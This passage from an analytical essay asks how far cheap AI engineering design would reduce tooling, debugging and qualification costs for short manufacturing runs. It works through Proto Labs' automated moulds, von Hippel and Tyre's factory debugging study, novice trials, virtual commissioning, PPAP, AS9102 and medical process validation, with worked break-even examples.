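|---|---|---|
| Original jig | 54 | 100 |
| Printed, design at full price | 42 | 87 |
| Machined, design free | 26 | 71 |
| Printed, AI design | 25 | 71 |
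| Printed, design free | 13 | 59 |

Printing together with today's imperfect AI design achieves about as much as free design would alone.

### Assembling the fixture from standard parts

A modular fixture is built on a steel base plate with a grid of accurately placed holes. The worker bolts standard pins, supports and clamps into the holes, uses the fixture for a batch, then takes it apart and reuses the pieces. This requires almost no machining, and if the shop already has the kit, the fixture can be ready the same day.

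*Validation of the Mechanical Behavior of an Aeronautical Fixing Turret* links the demand for flexible clamping to greater product variety and shorter runs. There seems to be no good independent measurement of the savings, so the drill-jig problem serves as a rough guide. Suppose a machinist takes two hours to build a modular version, at $8 an hour, and $4 of the kit's cost is charged to each build. Each build then costs $20, while a dedicated jig costs $219 to make. If the shop rebuilds the modular jig for every batch, the dedicated jig becomes cheaper with the 11th batch, or after about 110 parts in batches of ten.

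The example makes the modular version look better than it is, because the kit only holds the casting. The shop still needs a computer-controlled machine or a custom plate with bushings to guide the drill. Steel components withstand cutting forces far better than plastic and last for many jobs. But every bolted joint adds a little error, and a pin in the wrong hole puts every part in the batch out of position, so someone has to measure the first part after each rebuild.

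Software could probably do most of the design here, because it only has to choose from a list of parts and positions. It could also print a picture of each step with the hole numbers. A novice could then build the fixture, but might not be able to check it.

### Proto Labs and the aluminium mould

An injection mould consists of two metal blocks, conventionally steel, with a cavity between them into which a press forces molten plastic. Twin Cities Business' *Larry Lukis And Brad Cleveland* recounts that Lukis, who developed laser printers, had to wait weeks for moulded parts. He wrote software to automate the process and in 1999 founded the company that became Proto Labs, in Minnesota. It has been automating engineering labour for short production runs ever since, so it is the best available test of what happens when that labour gets cheap.

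The company's early patent, listed on Google Patents as *Automated custom mold manufacture* (2004), describes the method. The customer sends a CAD model, and the software puts it through four tests:

- The two halves of the mould must be able to separate in a straight line without catching on the part.
- Standard cutters must be able to reach every surface. A quarter-inch cutter, for example, reaches a little less than two inches deep.
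- Every thin piece of the mould must be strong enough in aluminium.
- The chosen plastic must fill the cavity and shrink evenly.

If the part fails, the customer gets back a model with the problem areas coloured and the nearest acceptable shape drawn in. If it passes, the software enlarges the cavity to allow for shrinkage, sets where the two halves of the mould meet, and places the pins that push the part out and the channels that let the plastic in. It then selects the cutters and writes the program for the mill. The price depends mainly on how long the mill will run.

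In its annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*), Proto Labs claimed to have greatly reduced or eliminated most of the one-off engineering labour, and said this was why it could offer competitive prices at low volumes. Its software produced tool paths in minutes, while other manufacturers could take hours or days. Mould designers still took part, but the software did much of their work.

Customers typically ordered one to ten machined parts or 25 to 100 moulded prototypes, as one would expect if the fixed cost had fallen. They reordered parts from about half of the moulds, typically up to 10,000 at a time. The company could ship in as little as one business day, though its customer guide, *Designing for Moldability* (2010), listed 10 to 15 business days as standard.

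Proto Labs' undated company listing, *Plastic Molding Services*, gives prices from $1,495 and claims first parts arrive in a third of the usual time. The blog Isegoria quotes the same starting price for a mould in 2013, with parts at a couple of dollars or less each. A $1,495 mould that makes parts for $2 each breaks even at 32 parts if the alternative is machining them for $50 each. Compared with a $10,000 steel mould that makes parts for $1 each, it is cheaper up to about 8,500 parts. The $50 and $1 are assumptions, but the resulting range is close to the one in which Proto Labs did business.

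### How much of the saving was software?

Customers had to accept the limits of the process. In 2010, Proto Labs cut its moulds from aluminium on three-axis mills, with some electrical discharge machining. It didn't offer internal threads, parts moulded around metal inserts, or one plastic moulded over another. Walls had to slope by roughly one degree for each of the first two inches of depth so that the part would come out. Some undercuts required a loose piece of metal that the operator removed from every part and put back by hand, so a cheaper mould could mean more labour per part.

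The mill was accurate to about 0.003 inches (0.08 mm), but shrinkage added more error. Based on the guide's figures, a four-inch part would be off by another 0.008 inches in a stable plastic such as ABS and 0.1 inches in a rubbery one.

Earlier estimates for conventional moulds help separate the two causes. ABIS Mould puts engineering for a simple mould at $1,500 to $6,000, at least as much as Proto Labs' entire starting price of $1,495. Proto Labs couldn't have charged so little if it had paid for that many hours of engineering, so the software was necessary. But subtracting ABIS Mould's engineering estimate from ZetarMold's $10,000 example would still leave a mould costing $4,000 to $8,500, so the rest of the reduction must have come from elsewhere.

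On these figures, cheaper design explains between 18% and 71% of the gap between $10,000 and $1,495. With Boyan Manufacturing's much lower design fees, it explains less than 4%. Automatic machine programming would raise both estimates. A defensible guess is that software accounts for about half the gap, but the prices come from different vendors and years, and Proto Labs' cheapest mould may be smaller than ZetarMold's example.

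Much of the saving on making the moulds came from using aluminium. According to the patent, aluminium saves money mainly because mills cut it faster than steel, and secondarily because the metal is cheaper. Sharing moulds also helped. *Automated multi-customer molding*, another of the company's patents, describes putting parts for several customers in a single block, which reduces the hardware needed for each.

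The split between designing the tooling and making it is partly artificial because the software worked only on standardised moulds. Every mould opened in a straight line, so the software could plan the cutting from one direction, and it had only a small, fixed set of cutters to choose from. General design programs of the time could handle far more kinds of part, but needed long sessions with a skilled user. Proto Labs accepted a narrower range of parts so that it could automate the work, and in 2012 it said that limits on what it could make were the main reason it couldn't fulfil many requests for quotations.

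The software was also expensive to develop. Proto Labs spent $9.1 million on research and development in 2012, some of it on new processes. It quoted on more than 310,000 designs that year, so the spending came to less than $30 a design. A toolroom that makes 50 jigs a year could never have paid for such a system. With general-purpose AI it might get similar software cheaply, but it would still have to standardise its plates, pins and cutters to get the full benefit.

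Proto Labs' machining service did something similar with fixtures. It made one to ten parts at a time using what the company called a proprietary fixturing process. The company didn't disclose the details, but it could hardly have paid a designer to start each fixture from scratch for so few parts.

### Proto Labs since 2012

Revenue at the company, which now calls itself Protolabs, rose from $126.0 million in 2012 to $533.1 million in 2025, Protolabs (2026) reported, and reached a record $154.3 million in the third quarter of 2026. Moulding revenue was up 12.5% on a year earlier. Proto Labs' *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists AI uses including pricing, choosing suppliers, inspecting moulded parts and verifying machine programs. A Protolabs customer guide still describes in-house experts who prepare each job for the machines, with some fixtures generated automatically.

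However, more software hasn't eliminated the remaining costs. Protolabs had 622 full-time employees at the end of 2012 and 2,280 at the end of 2025. Revenue per employee rose from about $203,000 to $234,000 but fell after inflation. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 60.4% in 2012 and 46.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures automation directly, because the company has added other services and may have had to lower its prices. Moulding has shrunk from 72% of revenue to roughly 30 to 35%, according to the trade-press article *3D Printing Financials*.

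Since 2021, Protolabs has expanded its range partly by sending orders to a network of outside manufacturers, which lets it offer larger and more complex parts. The network brought in $116.2 million in 2025, or 22% of revenue. The company closed its prototype moulding plant in Germany but still sells moulding in Europe.

### Tools that stay expensive

Large moulds cost more because they need more metal, bigger machines and bigger presses. The limits suggested in the patent were 50 square inches for the part's outline, about the size of a lunchbox lid, and 18 cubic inches for its volume. A deep, narrow slot in hard steel also raises the cost, because it often needs electrical discharge machining, which may wear out several electrodes.

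Tooling for hot processes can't be made from the cheap materials. A plastic fixture would soften beside a weld, and molten aluminium would destroy an aluminium mould, so die casters use special steels that keep their strength when hot.

Very precise tools need slow grinding and careful measurement. By a common rule of thumb, a gauge should be ten times as accurate as the tolerance it checks, so a gauge for a tolerance of 0.02 mm should be accurate to 0.002 mm. Warming a 200 mm steel gauge by one degree Celsius lengthens it by slightly more than 0.002 mm.

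A sheet metal shop can sometimes avoid buying a complete, expensive tool. SAE International describes a ceiling-light fitting for which the fabricator punches the holes with ordinary tools and uses a special die only for the bends. Each fitting then takes 30 seconds or less instead of two minutes.

Other parts justify the full price of tooling, but only in large numbers. In the same article, a $350,000 progressive die cut the price of a metal cage for circuit boards from $125 to $55. The die recovered its cost after 5,000 cages, which took five weeks because the customer bought 1,000 a week. If design was 15% of the die's cost, free design would lower the break-even point to 4,250 cages. A customer who needed 100 cages a year would still take more than 42 years to reach it.

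## Why do new jobs still need trial runs and debugging on the shop floor?

After the toolroom finishes a jig, somebody has to drill a few castings with it to see what goes wrong. Making the design or the jig cheaper doesn't remove this step. A better design may shorten it, by an amount that depends on how many of the faults a designer could have foreseen. The most detailed evidence comes from two machines that a large computer manufacturer developed for its own factories.

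### Twenty-seven problems with two machines

Both machines helped attach large chips to circuit boards, a process that starts with tiny dots of solder paste about as thick as toothpaste. The profiler scanned the dots with a laser to check their position and the amount of paste. The placer, a robot arm with a camera, set each component's metal legs on the dots.

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) lists 27 problems that appeared after the machines reached the factory, were serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Users or developers had known about five of them beforehand. Neither group had foreseen the other 22, which the table sorts by where the missing information was when the engineers designed the machines.

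| Where the information was | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the design laboratory, but nobody used it | 10 | Components slip on the solder paste |
| In the factory, but the designers didn't have it | 5 | Some boards are yellow |
| Nowhere yet; users created it later | 5 | Operators want a quicker way to move a component |
| Nowhere yet; other engineers in the plant created it later | 2 | A thinner coating confuses the laser |

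The placer's camera had to find metal patterns against the colour of the board, and it failed on the yellow boards. It had worked in the laboratory, where the sample boards from the factory happened to be green. The factory staff knew that the colour varied, but they didn't know the designers would be interested, and the designers didn't think to ask.

The designers knew the boards would have solder paste on them, but they tested with adhesive tape because real solder would have brought the laboratory under costly rules for hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways as the arm pressed them down, because the dots of paste were small mounds, firm enough to push a leg aside if it landed on the slope.

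The last two examples arose only after installation. Operators and designers had both assumed that anyone correcting a component's position would retype its coordinates. But the operators had to make corrections so often that they started using an obscure command several layers down in a menu, then asked for an easier way to reach it. Some months after the profiler arrived, other engineers thinned the plastic film on the boards to solve an unrelated problem. The laser light then passed through the film and bounced off metal inside the board, so the machine measured from the wrong surface.

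### What an ideal designer could have caught

An AI designer that made perfect use of everything in the laboratory might have prevented 10 of the 22 surprises (45%). If it had also surveyed the factory, it might have prevented 15 (68%). No designer could have prevented the other seven by thinking harder, because the facts behind them didn't exist yet.

Von Hippel and Tyre give two reasons why even the ten would have been difficult. First, a circuit board has many properties, such as size, weight, flexibility and chemical composition, and any of them might clash with the machine. In this case the trouble came from a particular shade of yellow. Second, the relevance of a fact depends on the design. The colour of the boards became relevant only when the engineers chose a camera, and yellow caused trouble because that camera and its lighting couldn't pick out metal against it. Engineers often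 change such choices during a project, and the relevant facts then change too.

That argument is partly about how much attention it takes to check for problems, which AI has reduced since 1995. Suppose a casting has 50 properties that might matter, and the jig and drilling machine have 100 features between them. An engineer who spent a minute on each of the 5,000 combinations would need 83 hours. An AI system could check them all again after every design change. But if it flagged 2% of them, someone would have to look into 100 warnings, which would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each. There seems to be no published test of how well current models predict faults of this kind.

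Surveying the factory also costs money. Von Hippel (2005), in *Users’ Low-Cost Innovation Niches*, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to the person who needs it in a form that person can use. The chapter cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which moving the knowledge took 19% of the project's cost on average, with a range of 2 to 59%. An AI agent could photograph every batch of castings and interview every operator for much less. It would have more trouble learning about things people do without knowing it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi noted that swimmers stay afloat partly by never emptying their lungs completely, but are probably unaware of it. Similarly, a machinist who always twists a casting slightly as it goes into the jig may not mention it in an interview.

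Some of the seven later problems might have been smaller if an AI system had remained in use after installation. A system with information about how the profiler worked might have warned the engineers if they had consulted it before thinning the film. But the operators learned what they wanted from the placer only by using it.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. They come from two machines at one company, and both used new laser or camera technology, which can go wrong in many more ways than a drill jig. The list also leaves out the problems the designers prevented, and it counts an awkward menu the same as a machine that measures wrongly. In one respect the factory had an easier task than a shop that redesigns work for novices, because trained technicians ran the machines and could describe what was going wrong.

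Von Hippel and Tyre found that most clashes with existing factory conditions came to light within a month. If the faults in a new jig took that long to appear, a job of 160 castings, made at 50 a month, would be almost a third finished before the shop had found most of them.

### Finding the cause

Noticing a fault is usually easier than explaining it. In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) went back to the same 27 problems to see how the engineers had solved them. The engineers could understand only two of the problems without seeing them. They made 61 trips between the laboratory and the factory, each a drive of two or three hours. On 87% of these trips they went mainly to look at, measure or try something, and on the other 13% they went mainly to work out ideas with colleagues or users.

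In one case, the placer set components down further and further from their proper positions. After talking to the users by phone, the engineer concluded that they must be programming it wrongly, which they denied. When the engineer finally visited, it was obvious that two screws on the camera head had come loose. Anyone in the factory could have seen them, but the engineer said the problem "is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data": the users didn't know that the screws mattered, and the engineer hadn't known to ask about them.

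An AI system with a camera on the machine and full knowledge of the machine's design might have found the loose screws on the first day. Such diagnosis could save much of the driving, and it would give a small shop expertise it could never hire.

Other causes don't show up on camera. When the profiler's readings began to drift, the engineer had to move between the factory and the laboratory seven times. Specialists at an outside laboratory suggested a new test, which eventually pointed to a worn coupling inside the machine. The engineer took the machine apart to confirm this, then designed a better coupling with a colleague and went back to fit it. AI might have suggested the coupling as the cause sooner, but someone would still have had to run the tests, open the machine and make the new part. No one seems to have measured how much AI diagnosis shortens debugging on a new job.

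### What the trials cost

Manufacturers call the period between the end of development and full-capacity production the ramp-up. Early in the ramp-up, firms often understand the process poorly, and corrections cost money and can delay the product's launch (Kim, Glock and Emde, 2021, *Production planning for a ramp-up process in a multi-stage production system*).

New jobs still need trial runs and debugging partly because the people who develop a process usually aren't the ones who run it. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes how highly trained staff develop a process in small batches on excellent equipment, and then an ordinary workforce has to run it in large volumes on equipment that may not hold the same tolerances. Redesigning work for novices deliberately widens the skill gap between the two groups.

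Scrap raises the cost of every good part. If each attempt costs $10 and 80% of the parts are good, each good part costs $12.50. If only 50% are good, each costs $20. *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, whose examples come from hard disk drives, finds that low yields can double a product's cost or raise it even more.

Trials also take up machines that could be making parts for sale. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) treat this as a trade-off over time. A new product often sells at its highest price during the ramp-up, so experiments then lose the most revenue per hour, but early lessons are also the most valuable because they improve every part that follows.

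A drill jig needs far less trial and debugging than a disk drive. Still, suppose the first trial takes four hours and shows that the clamp distorts the casting. The toolroom spends four hours moving the clamp, at $16.75 an hour, and the shop runs a second trial a week later. At the rates in the textbook problem, the machinist, the novice and the machine together cost $23.25 an hour. Each spoiled casting is worth $10.

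| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| First trial, four hours | $93 |
| Four spoiled castings | $40 |
| Correcting the jig, four hours | $67 |
| Second trial, four hours | $93 |
| Two spoiled castings | $20 |
| Savings lost by drilling the old way for another week | $101 |
| Total | $414 |

If the design had put the clamp in the right place from the start, the shop would have saved the last four items, or $281. That is slightly more than the $250 it would have saved if the design had been free. The example supports Vacca's argument that the way to save on debugging is to design a more robust tool.

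Cheap design also makes it tempting to keep improving a job that already works. Terwiesch and Xu explain why this can backfire. In their model, a factory's knowledge of its process grows with the effort it puts into learning and shrinks whenever someone changes the process. With L for the total learning effort so far, R for the total amount of change, and a and b for how strongly each one counts, the level of knowledge is

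K = K₀ + aL − bR

where K₀ is what the factory knew at the start. The workers haven't forgotten anything after a change, but some of what they learned no longer applies. Terwiesch and Xu compare this to a pianist who has practised one piece and then switches to a harder one.

It can be best to delay changes to a production process even when the changes are free. This is most likely when engineers know little about the process at first, learning is hard, demand grows quickly and the product will sell for only a short time. Intel follows a strict version of this policy, called "copy exactly", in its chip factories. It uses the same equipment for mass production as it did for development, even when newer machines are available, and waits until yields are high before letting engineers modify the process.

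Improving the drill jig to cut drilling time from 15 minutes to 14 saves about 25 cents a part. If the new version needs one more trial, which costs $133 including the spoiled castings, the improvement pays for itself only after 524 more parts, even if the design and the new jig cost nothing.

### Watching a novice

A jig that works for a machinist can still fail for a novice. The machinist fills gaps in the instructions without noticing, for instance by brushing away a chip, so a trial run by the machinist won't reveal them. Someone who has never done the job has to try the jig and the instructions while an observer watches silently, because a hint such as "other way round" at the wrong moment hides the fault the trial is meant to find.

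The mistakes are often small and hard to predict. A novice may tighten the clamp before the casting touches the pins, or read the number on guide 6 as a 9. Marking a line under the 6 fixes the second problem and costs almost nothing, but no one knows to add it until they have seen someone misread the number.

How many people to watch depends on how common the mistakes are. If a share p of novices would make a certain mistake on a first attempt, the chance that at least one of n novices makes it during the trial is

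1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Novices who would make the mistake | Chance of seeing it with one novice | With five | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |

Five people will therefore find the worst faults but miss most of the uncommon ones. If each person takes an hour while the machinist watches, the trial costs $116 in wages and machine time.

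Finding fresh testers may be harder than paying them. Anyone who has used the jig once is no longer new to it, so three rounds of corrections with five novices each require 15 people. A single tester who repeats the job, as in the trial of von Arx and colleagues' AI-written manuals, gets faster with practice whether or not the instructions improve. The laboratory experiment in *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* found that people also carry learning from one new task to the next, and that watching and imitating others helps them do so. A crew that has been through several launches will probably start the next one faster, but it will be a poor test of whether a complete beginner can follow the instructions.

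An AI system could check the instructions for ambiguous steps first, which would save some of the testers for problems that show up only in use. It probably couldn't replace the testers, because a language model learns about drilling from text and can't try the steps by hand. The medium matters too. Von Arx and colleagues cite research in which assembly times and error rates changed with the medium even though the content stayed the same, so a trial with printed sheets isn't enough to tell how well a headset would work.

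A short trial will usually miss rare mistakes. If a novice loads one casting in 200 the wrong way round, a trial of 50 castings has only a 22% chance of including such a mistake, while a run of 2,400 would include about 12. A camera over the jig could help a good deal by checking every part in regular production and stopping the worker before a misloaded casting is drilled. The shop would then keep learning after the trial without paying someone to watch. A jig shaped so that the casting fits only one way is safer than a camera.

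### Testing on a simulated machine

Many redesigned jobs include some automatic equipment, such as a press that closes only when a sensor detects the part. The equipment's control software has to work before the novice can start. In virtual commissioning, engineers debug this software by connecting it to a computer model of the machine, often while the toolroom is still building the real one.

*Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme* (Wünsch, 2008) describes an experiment in which 60 people programmed and started up a small can press with 10 actuators and 17 sensors. Half of them could test their software on a simulated press first. When they moved to the real one, their software met 84% of the requirements on average, compared with 37% for the others. They needed about 75% less time at the real machine, but only about 15% less time overall, because they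 had done more of the work beforehand.

The participants also received a ready-made simulation of the press. The task took two and a half hours on average, so a saving of 15% was about 25 minutes. A firm that needed longer than that to build the simulation would have lost time on a single press. It might still have saved money, since an hour at a desk costs less than an hour at an idle machine. Comparable figures from real projects are hard to get. *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006), an earlier article on the experiment, explains that start-up work is too unpredictable for firms to measure the time they have saved.

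Virtual commissioning can have only a limited effect on a project's duration. According to figures Wünsch quotes from the German machine tool builders' association, start-up takes 15 to 25% of that duration. Up to 90% of start-up time is spent on electrical and control systems, and up to 70% of that portion is spent on software errors. Removing every software error would therefore shorten the project by at most 9 to 16%. Wünsch also cites an older estimate that simulation can check 80% of a machine's functions in advance. The rest, mostly setting up drives and adjusting sensors, has to wait for the hardware.

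Kunz, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual Commissioning and the Use of Extended Reality and Automated Testing*, surveyed 30 practitioners in Germany, mostly from large companies. Just over half used virtual commissioning, and about 70% of those did so only rarely or occasionally. The most common obstacle, named by 89%, was the effort of building the models. Engineers also have to keep the models up to date, and Nowinski, Eble and colleagues (2025), in *Durchgängige virtuelle Inbetriebnahme*, report that the requirements for control systems and their simulations increasingly change at short notice.

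Building and updating models is engineering labour, so cheap AI could remove the main obstacle, and it could also write the tests. Kunz and colleagues cite a study in which automatically created tests of control code were about as thorough as manual ones and took up to 90% less time. Cheap engineering could therefore reduce the cost of trials as well as design, at least for automatic equipment. The hand-operated drill jig has no software to test, though a simulation could still have shown that the clamp would bend the casting.

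A simulation is cheap partly because it leaves things out. In von Hippel's example of a simulated car crash, an engineer studying the wheel suspension needn't calculate what happens to the tail lights. But engineers can leave out only what they believe is irrelevant, and the placer's designers believed solder paste was irrelevant when they used tape. A simulation with flat, sticky dots would have misled them in the same way. AI could build more complete models at the same price, but somebody would still have to measure how firm the paste is.

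### More ideas than anyone can test

When design gets easier, firms will have more designs to try, and testing could become the bottleneck. Something similar may already be happening in science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck and ranks checking a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for policymakers and research funders. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI may make hypotheses much easier to produce, but notes that human experts still chose which of one AI system's biomedical hypotheses to test in the lab.

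A shop can ignore most of its untested ideas, and it should do so for short runs. Suppose AI supplies any number of jig designs for free, and each is equally likely to need any time between 10 and 20 minutes per part. The best of n designs then takes 10 + 10/(n + 1) minutes on average, which is 15 minutes for one design, 13.3 for two and 12.5 for three. Each jig costs $219 to make in the toolroom and $133 to try, or $352 in total. Trying a second design therefore pays only if the shop will drill at least 831 castings, and trying a third pays only if it will drill at least 1,662.

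A shop can get some of this gain without the extra trials by choosing better designs to test. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that where physical experiments remain the slowest step, AI can use earlier results to improve the design of the next one. Similarly, software could estimate the loading and drilling times for 50 jigs, and the shop could build only the most promising. The estimates would be least reliable for the steps a novice does by hand, so records from earlier trials would be valuable.

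Cheaper design makes more jobs worth redesigning, so a queue for trials is more likely to form. If one machinist can complete trials for 40 new jobs a year, and cheaper design raises the number worth doing from 30 to 60 a year, then 20 jobs a year will have to wait. The shop could train a second person to run trials, but that person would need to know enough about drilling to tell a bad jig from a bad casting. Customers who require a set number of test parts would lengthen the queue.

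## What must be qualified before production, however cheap the design?

A drill jig that has passed its trials can usually go straight into production, although makers of car, aircraft and medical parts often have to qualify the process first. AI can draft much of the paperwork, but someone still has to make and measure real parts. The rules are most burdensome for jobs that are already approved, because a new fixture or order of operations can mean applying for approval again.

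### Car parts

Car makers and their suppliers approve new parts through the production part approval process (PPAP). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, publishes the PPAP manual, and ANSI's catalogue page, *AIAG*, still lists the fourth edition, from 2006. Customers add their own rules. The *Quality Assurance Supplier Manual* (2026) from Astemo, a large maker of car components, sets out a typical sequence.

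The supplier first draws a flow diagram of the process, lists the ways each step could fail and writes a control plan, which specifies what to check during production. It then makes at least 300 parts in a run lasting between an hour and a full shift, unless Astemo agrees in writing to another number. The run must use the real production site, tools, gauges and settings. The supplier measures parts from every cavity of a mould or die and submits the results with a sample. Astemo reviews the file, takes two weeks to measure the sample itself and may try a batch on its own line. It pays for the tooling only after all these steps succeed.

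At 15 minutes each, 300 castings from the drill-jig problem would take 75 hours, so the shop would have to negotiate a smaller run. The shop can normally sell the castings if the customer approves them, but if the clamp has bent all 300, it loses $3,000 at $10 a casting. That is more than three times the $869 it spent on the jig and its trials, which is a good reason to finish debugging before the run.

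Measurements reveal more per part than a simple pass or fail. For each critical dimension, the supplier calculates a capability index:

Cpk = (distance from the average to the nearer limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

Suppose a hole may be up to 0.1 mm out of position in either direction. If the holes are 0.02 mm off on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016 mm, Cpk is 0.08/0.048, or 1.67, which is a common target for new car parts.

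The supplier also has to show that it can trust its gauges. Motherson's *Appendix L Ford CSR*, which passes Ford's requirements on to suppliers, demands a study of every gauge used under the control plan. In the usual design, three people each measure the same ten parts three times, in random order and without seeing earlier readings. The 90 readings show how much one person's results vary (σ₁) and how much results differ between people (σ₂). The combined error is

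σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If σ₁ is 0.004 mm and σ₂ is 0.003 mm, σ is 0.005 mm. Six times that is 0.03 mm, or 15% of the hole's 0.2 mm tolerance. By a common rule of thumb, a gauge is acceptable below 10% and unacceptable above 30%, with anything in between a matter of judgement. At one reading a minute, the study takes an hour and a half. If novices will do the measuring in production, they should take the readings in the study too.

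The complete file has 18 items. By a rough count, AI could draft or assemble ten of them, such as the flow diagram and the list of possible failures, while the other eight need parts or measurements. Customers can ask to see anything from a one-page warrant to the full evidence, but *The Myths and Realities of Proper PPAP Submissions*, from the fastener distributor Optimas, warns that the supplier has to complete all 18 items regardless.

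*How long does a customer PPAP take to create*, from the electronic component maker Littelfuse, gives an average of one day for the warrant alone and four weeks for the usual full submission. The one-day figure probably assumes the company already has the data. Littelfuse attributes the four weeks to the amount of data it has to collect. AI could shorten any of that time spent searching old records, but not the time spent measuring.

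### Aircraft parts

Aerospace suppliers carry out a first article inspection under the AS9102 standard. The current American edition is Revision C, from June 2023 (International Aerospace Quality Group, IAQG, standards register, 2026). The inspection needs far fewer parts than PPAP. L3Harris, a defence contractor, asks its suppliers to inspect one or more parts from the first production run (*First Article Inspections*).

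Before the inspection, the firm plans what evidence it needs and confirms that its material sources are approved. Any gauges and tooling made specially for the part must be qualified and traceable, according to IAQG's *First Article Inspection 9102B Updated FAQs* (2015), whose guidance is now part of Revision C. An inspector then numbers every dimension and note on the drawing, measures each feature and enters the result on a form. Another form identifies the part, and a third covers its materials and special processes, such as heat treatment.

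AI could do most of the numbering and form-filling, and it could write the program for a coordinate measuring machine, which touches the part with a probe at set points. For a single part, writing that program may take longer than running it.

Defence work limits which AI systems a shop can use. *AS9102 FAI Standard* (2025), from the aircraft-structures maker Sonaca NA, forbids suppliers from creating or storing inspection reports for military programmes in a cloud system that doesn't meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard. Sonaca also wants two people to sign each report.

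The contract manufacturer Anzer says a first article inspection costs $2,000 to $10,000, depending on complexity. It doesn't explain how it got these figures, and inspecting a casting with four holes might well cost less.

Revision C made the standard stricter for short runs by removing the previous edition's exemption for one-off production orders (IAQG, *9102 Summary of Changes*, 2023). Ferris (2022), in *Flight Worthy*, gives spares for a product no longer in production as an example of such an order. Ferris helped write the revision and says the team dropped the exemption because so many firms had misinterpreted it.

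### Medical devices

A medical device maker first has to decide whether a process needs validation. The international standard ISO 13485, quoted in Oriel STAT MATRIX's *Medical device revalidation process*, requires a firm to validate any process whose output it cannot verify by later monitoring or measurement. A firm can measure a drilled hole, but it usually tests a sealed sterile pouch by pulling it apart, so it has to validate the sealing process.

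The standard gives little detail on how to validate, so the industry relies on *Process Validation Guidance* (2004) from the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a former group of regulators and manufacturers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued newer guidance in 2011, but it covers drugs, not devices, according to Falcone's *Regulatory Basics of Process and Design Validation*. The GHTF recommends validation for sterile sealing, plating and injection moulding. It accepts ordinary inspection for manual cutting and for making and testing wiring harnesses, and lets the firm decide whether to validate some hand assembly. Many jobs that suit novices could therefore avoid validation.

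GHTF illustrates the three stages of validation with an invented company that buys a new heat sealer for pouches. In installation qualification, the staff check that the machine has the right power and air supply, and calibrate it. In operational qualification, they look for settings that work even in the worst case. They try about 90 combinations of time, temperature, pressure and pouch size, then seal 190 products at each of three settings. In performance qualification, they make each of two products for a week under normal conditions. The whole exercise takes about 12 weeks.

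The trials in the example show that seal strength varies too much at 150°C, the bottom of the permitted range, so the company raises the minimum to 155°C. They also show that the machine needs at least 20 minutes to warm up, which a novice's instructions would have to include.

Better planning could have avoided some of these trials. The first 54 cover every combination of three times, three temperatures, three pressures and two pouch sizes. A standard Box–Behnken experimental design would need about 30. Small firms may have no one who knows such methods, so AI could reduce the physical work as well as write the test plan and final report, but it couldn't remove the two weeks of production.

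GHTF also recommends challenge tests, in which someone tries to make a safeguard fail. For example, if a fixture should accept a part in only one orientation, the tester would try to force it in using the others.

### Changes that reopen an approval

Redesigning a job for novices is likely to require a new review under all three systems. Astemo requires a new submission when production uses new or modified tools, when the process or method changes in any way, and when tooling has been idle for a year, though its quality staff can waive this requirement. According to Assembly Magazine, a customer and supplier can also scale the submission to the risk of the change.

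AS9102 is more flexible about changes. The firm must evaluate whether the earlier results still hold after a two-year gap in production or a new fixture, process, inspection method or machine program. It then repeats only the affected part of the inspection, or all of it if necessary. Boeing wants a record of this review, including who authorised the change. AI could list the dimensions a new jig affects, but under Revision C a team from several departments has to make the decision.

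GHTF tells device makers to evaluate changes in procedures, equipment and personnel. Redesign for novices changes all three.

### The same jig with and without an approval

Multiplying every dollar figure in the drill-jig problem by four brings it closer to present prices without changing the break-even run length. The machinist then earns $32 an hour. Designing the jig costs $1,000, making it costs $876, and trials with the shop's own checks cost $1,600. The jig saves $35 a part.

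Suppose two shops already drill this casting by hand and want to switch to the jig. One makes brackets for garden sheds and can start as soon as the jig works. The other supplies an aircraft maker and has to repeat its first article inspection. The table uses both ends of Anzer's range, plus an assumed $400 for a partial inspection of only the holes.

| Shop | Inspection | Break-even, design at full price | Break-even, design free | Reduction |
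|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed brackets | None | 100 | 71 | 29% |
| Aircraft, partial inspection | $400 | 111 | 83 | 26% |
| Aircraft, full inspection, low estimate | $2,000 | 157 | 128 | 18% |
| Aircraft, full inspection, high estimate | $10,000 | 386 | 357 | 7% |

Free design lowers the break-even run length by about 29 parts in every case, but that reduction matters less as inspection gets more expensive. AI could also cut the cost of inspection. If half of the $2,000 inspection cost is paperwork, and AI makes both the paperwork and the design free, the break-even run length falls from 157 parts to 100. That share is a guess, because Anzer doesn't break down its figures.

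A new part, by contrast, needs a first article inspection whether a machinist marks it out or a novice uses the jig, so the inspection costs roughly the same either way and doesn't affect the comparison. The aircraft supplier would then break even at about the same run length as the maker of shed brackets. It therefore pays to redesign the job before the first inspection, and fast AI design makes it easier to have the jig ready by then.

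Repeated improvements are harder to justify. When drilling time was cut from 15 minutes to 14, it took another 524 parts to recover the cost of one extra trial, even with a free design and jig. Adding a $2,000 inspection raises that to about 2,490 parts. A shop with a steady supply of inexpensive design improvements would do better to save them up and requalify once for all of them.

### Ways to qualify with less work

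Plenty of manufacturing requires no formal qualification, so cheap design has its full effect there. Regulated firms can sometimes spread the cost of qualification across products. Under AS9102, a firm can reuse the results for one part for identical features of similar parts, provided it makes them in an identical way. Suppose the aircraft supplier drills four similar castings and pays $2,000 to inspect the first, then $400 to inspect the unique features of each of the others. The average inspection cost is $800, which lowers the break-even run length from 157 parts to 123, even if every casting has its own jig and design.

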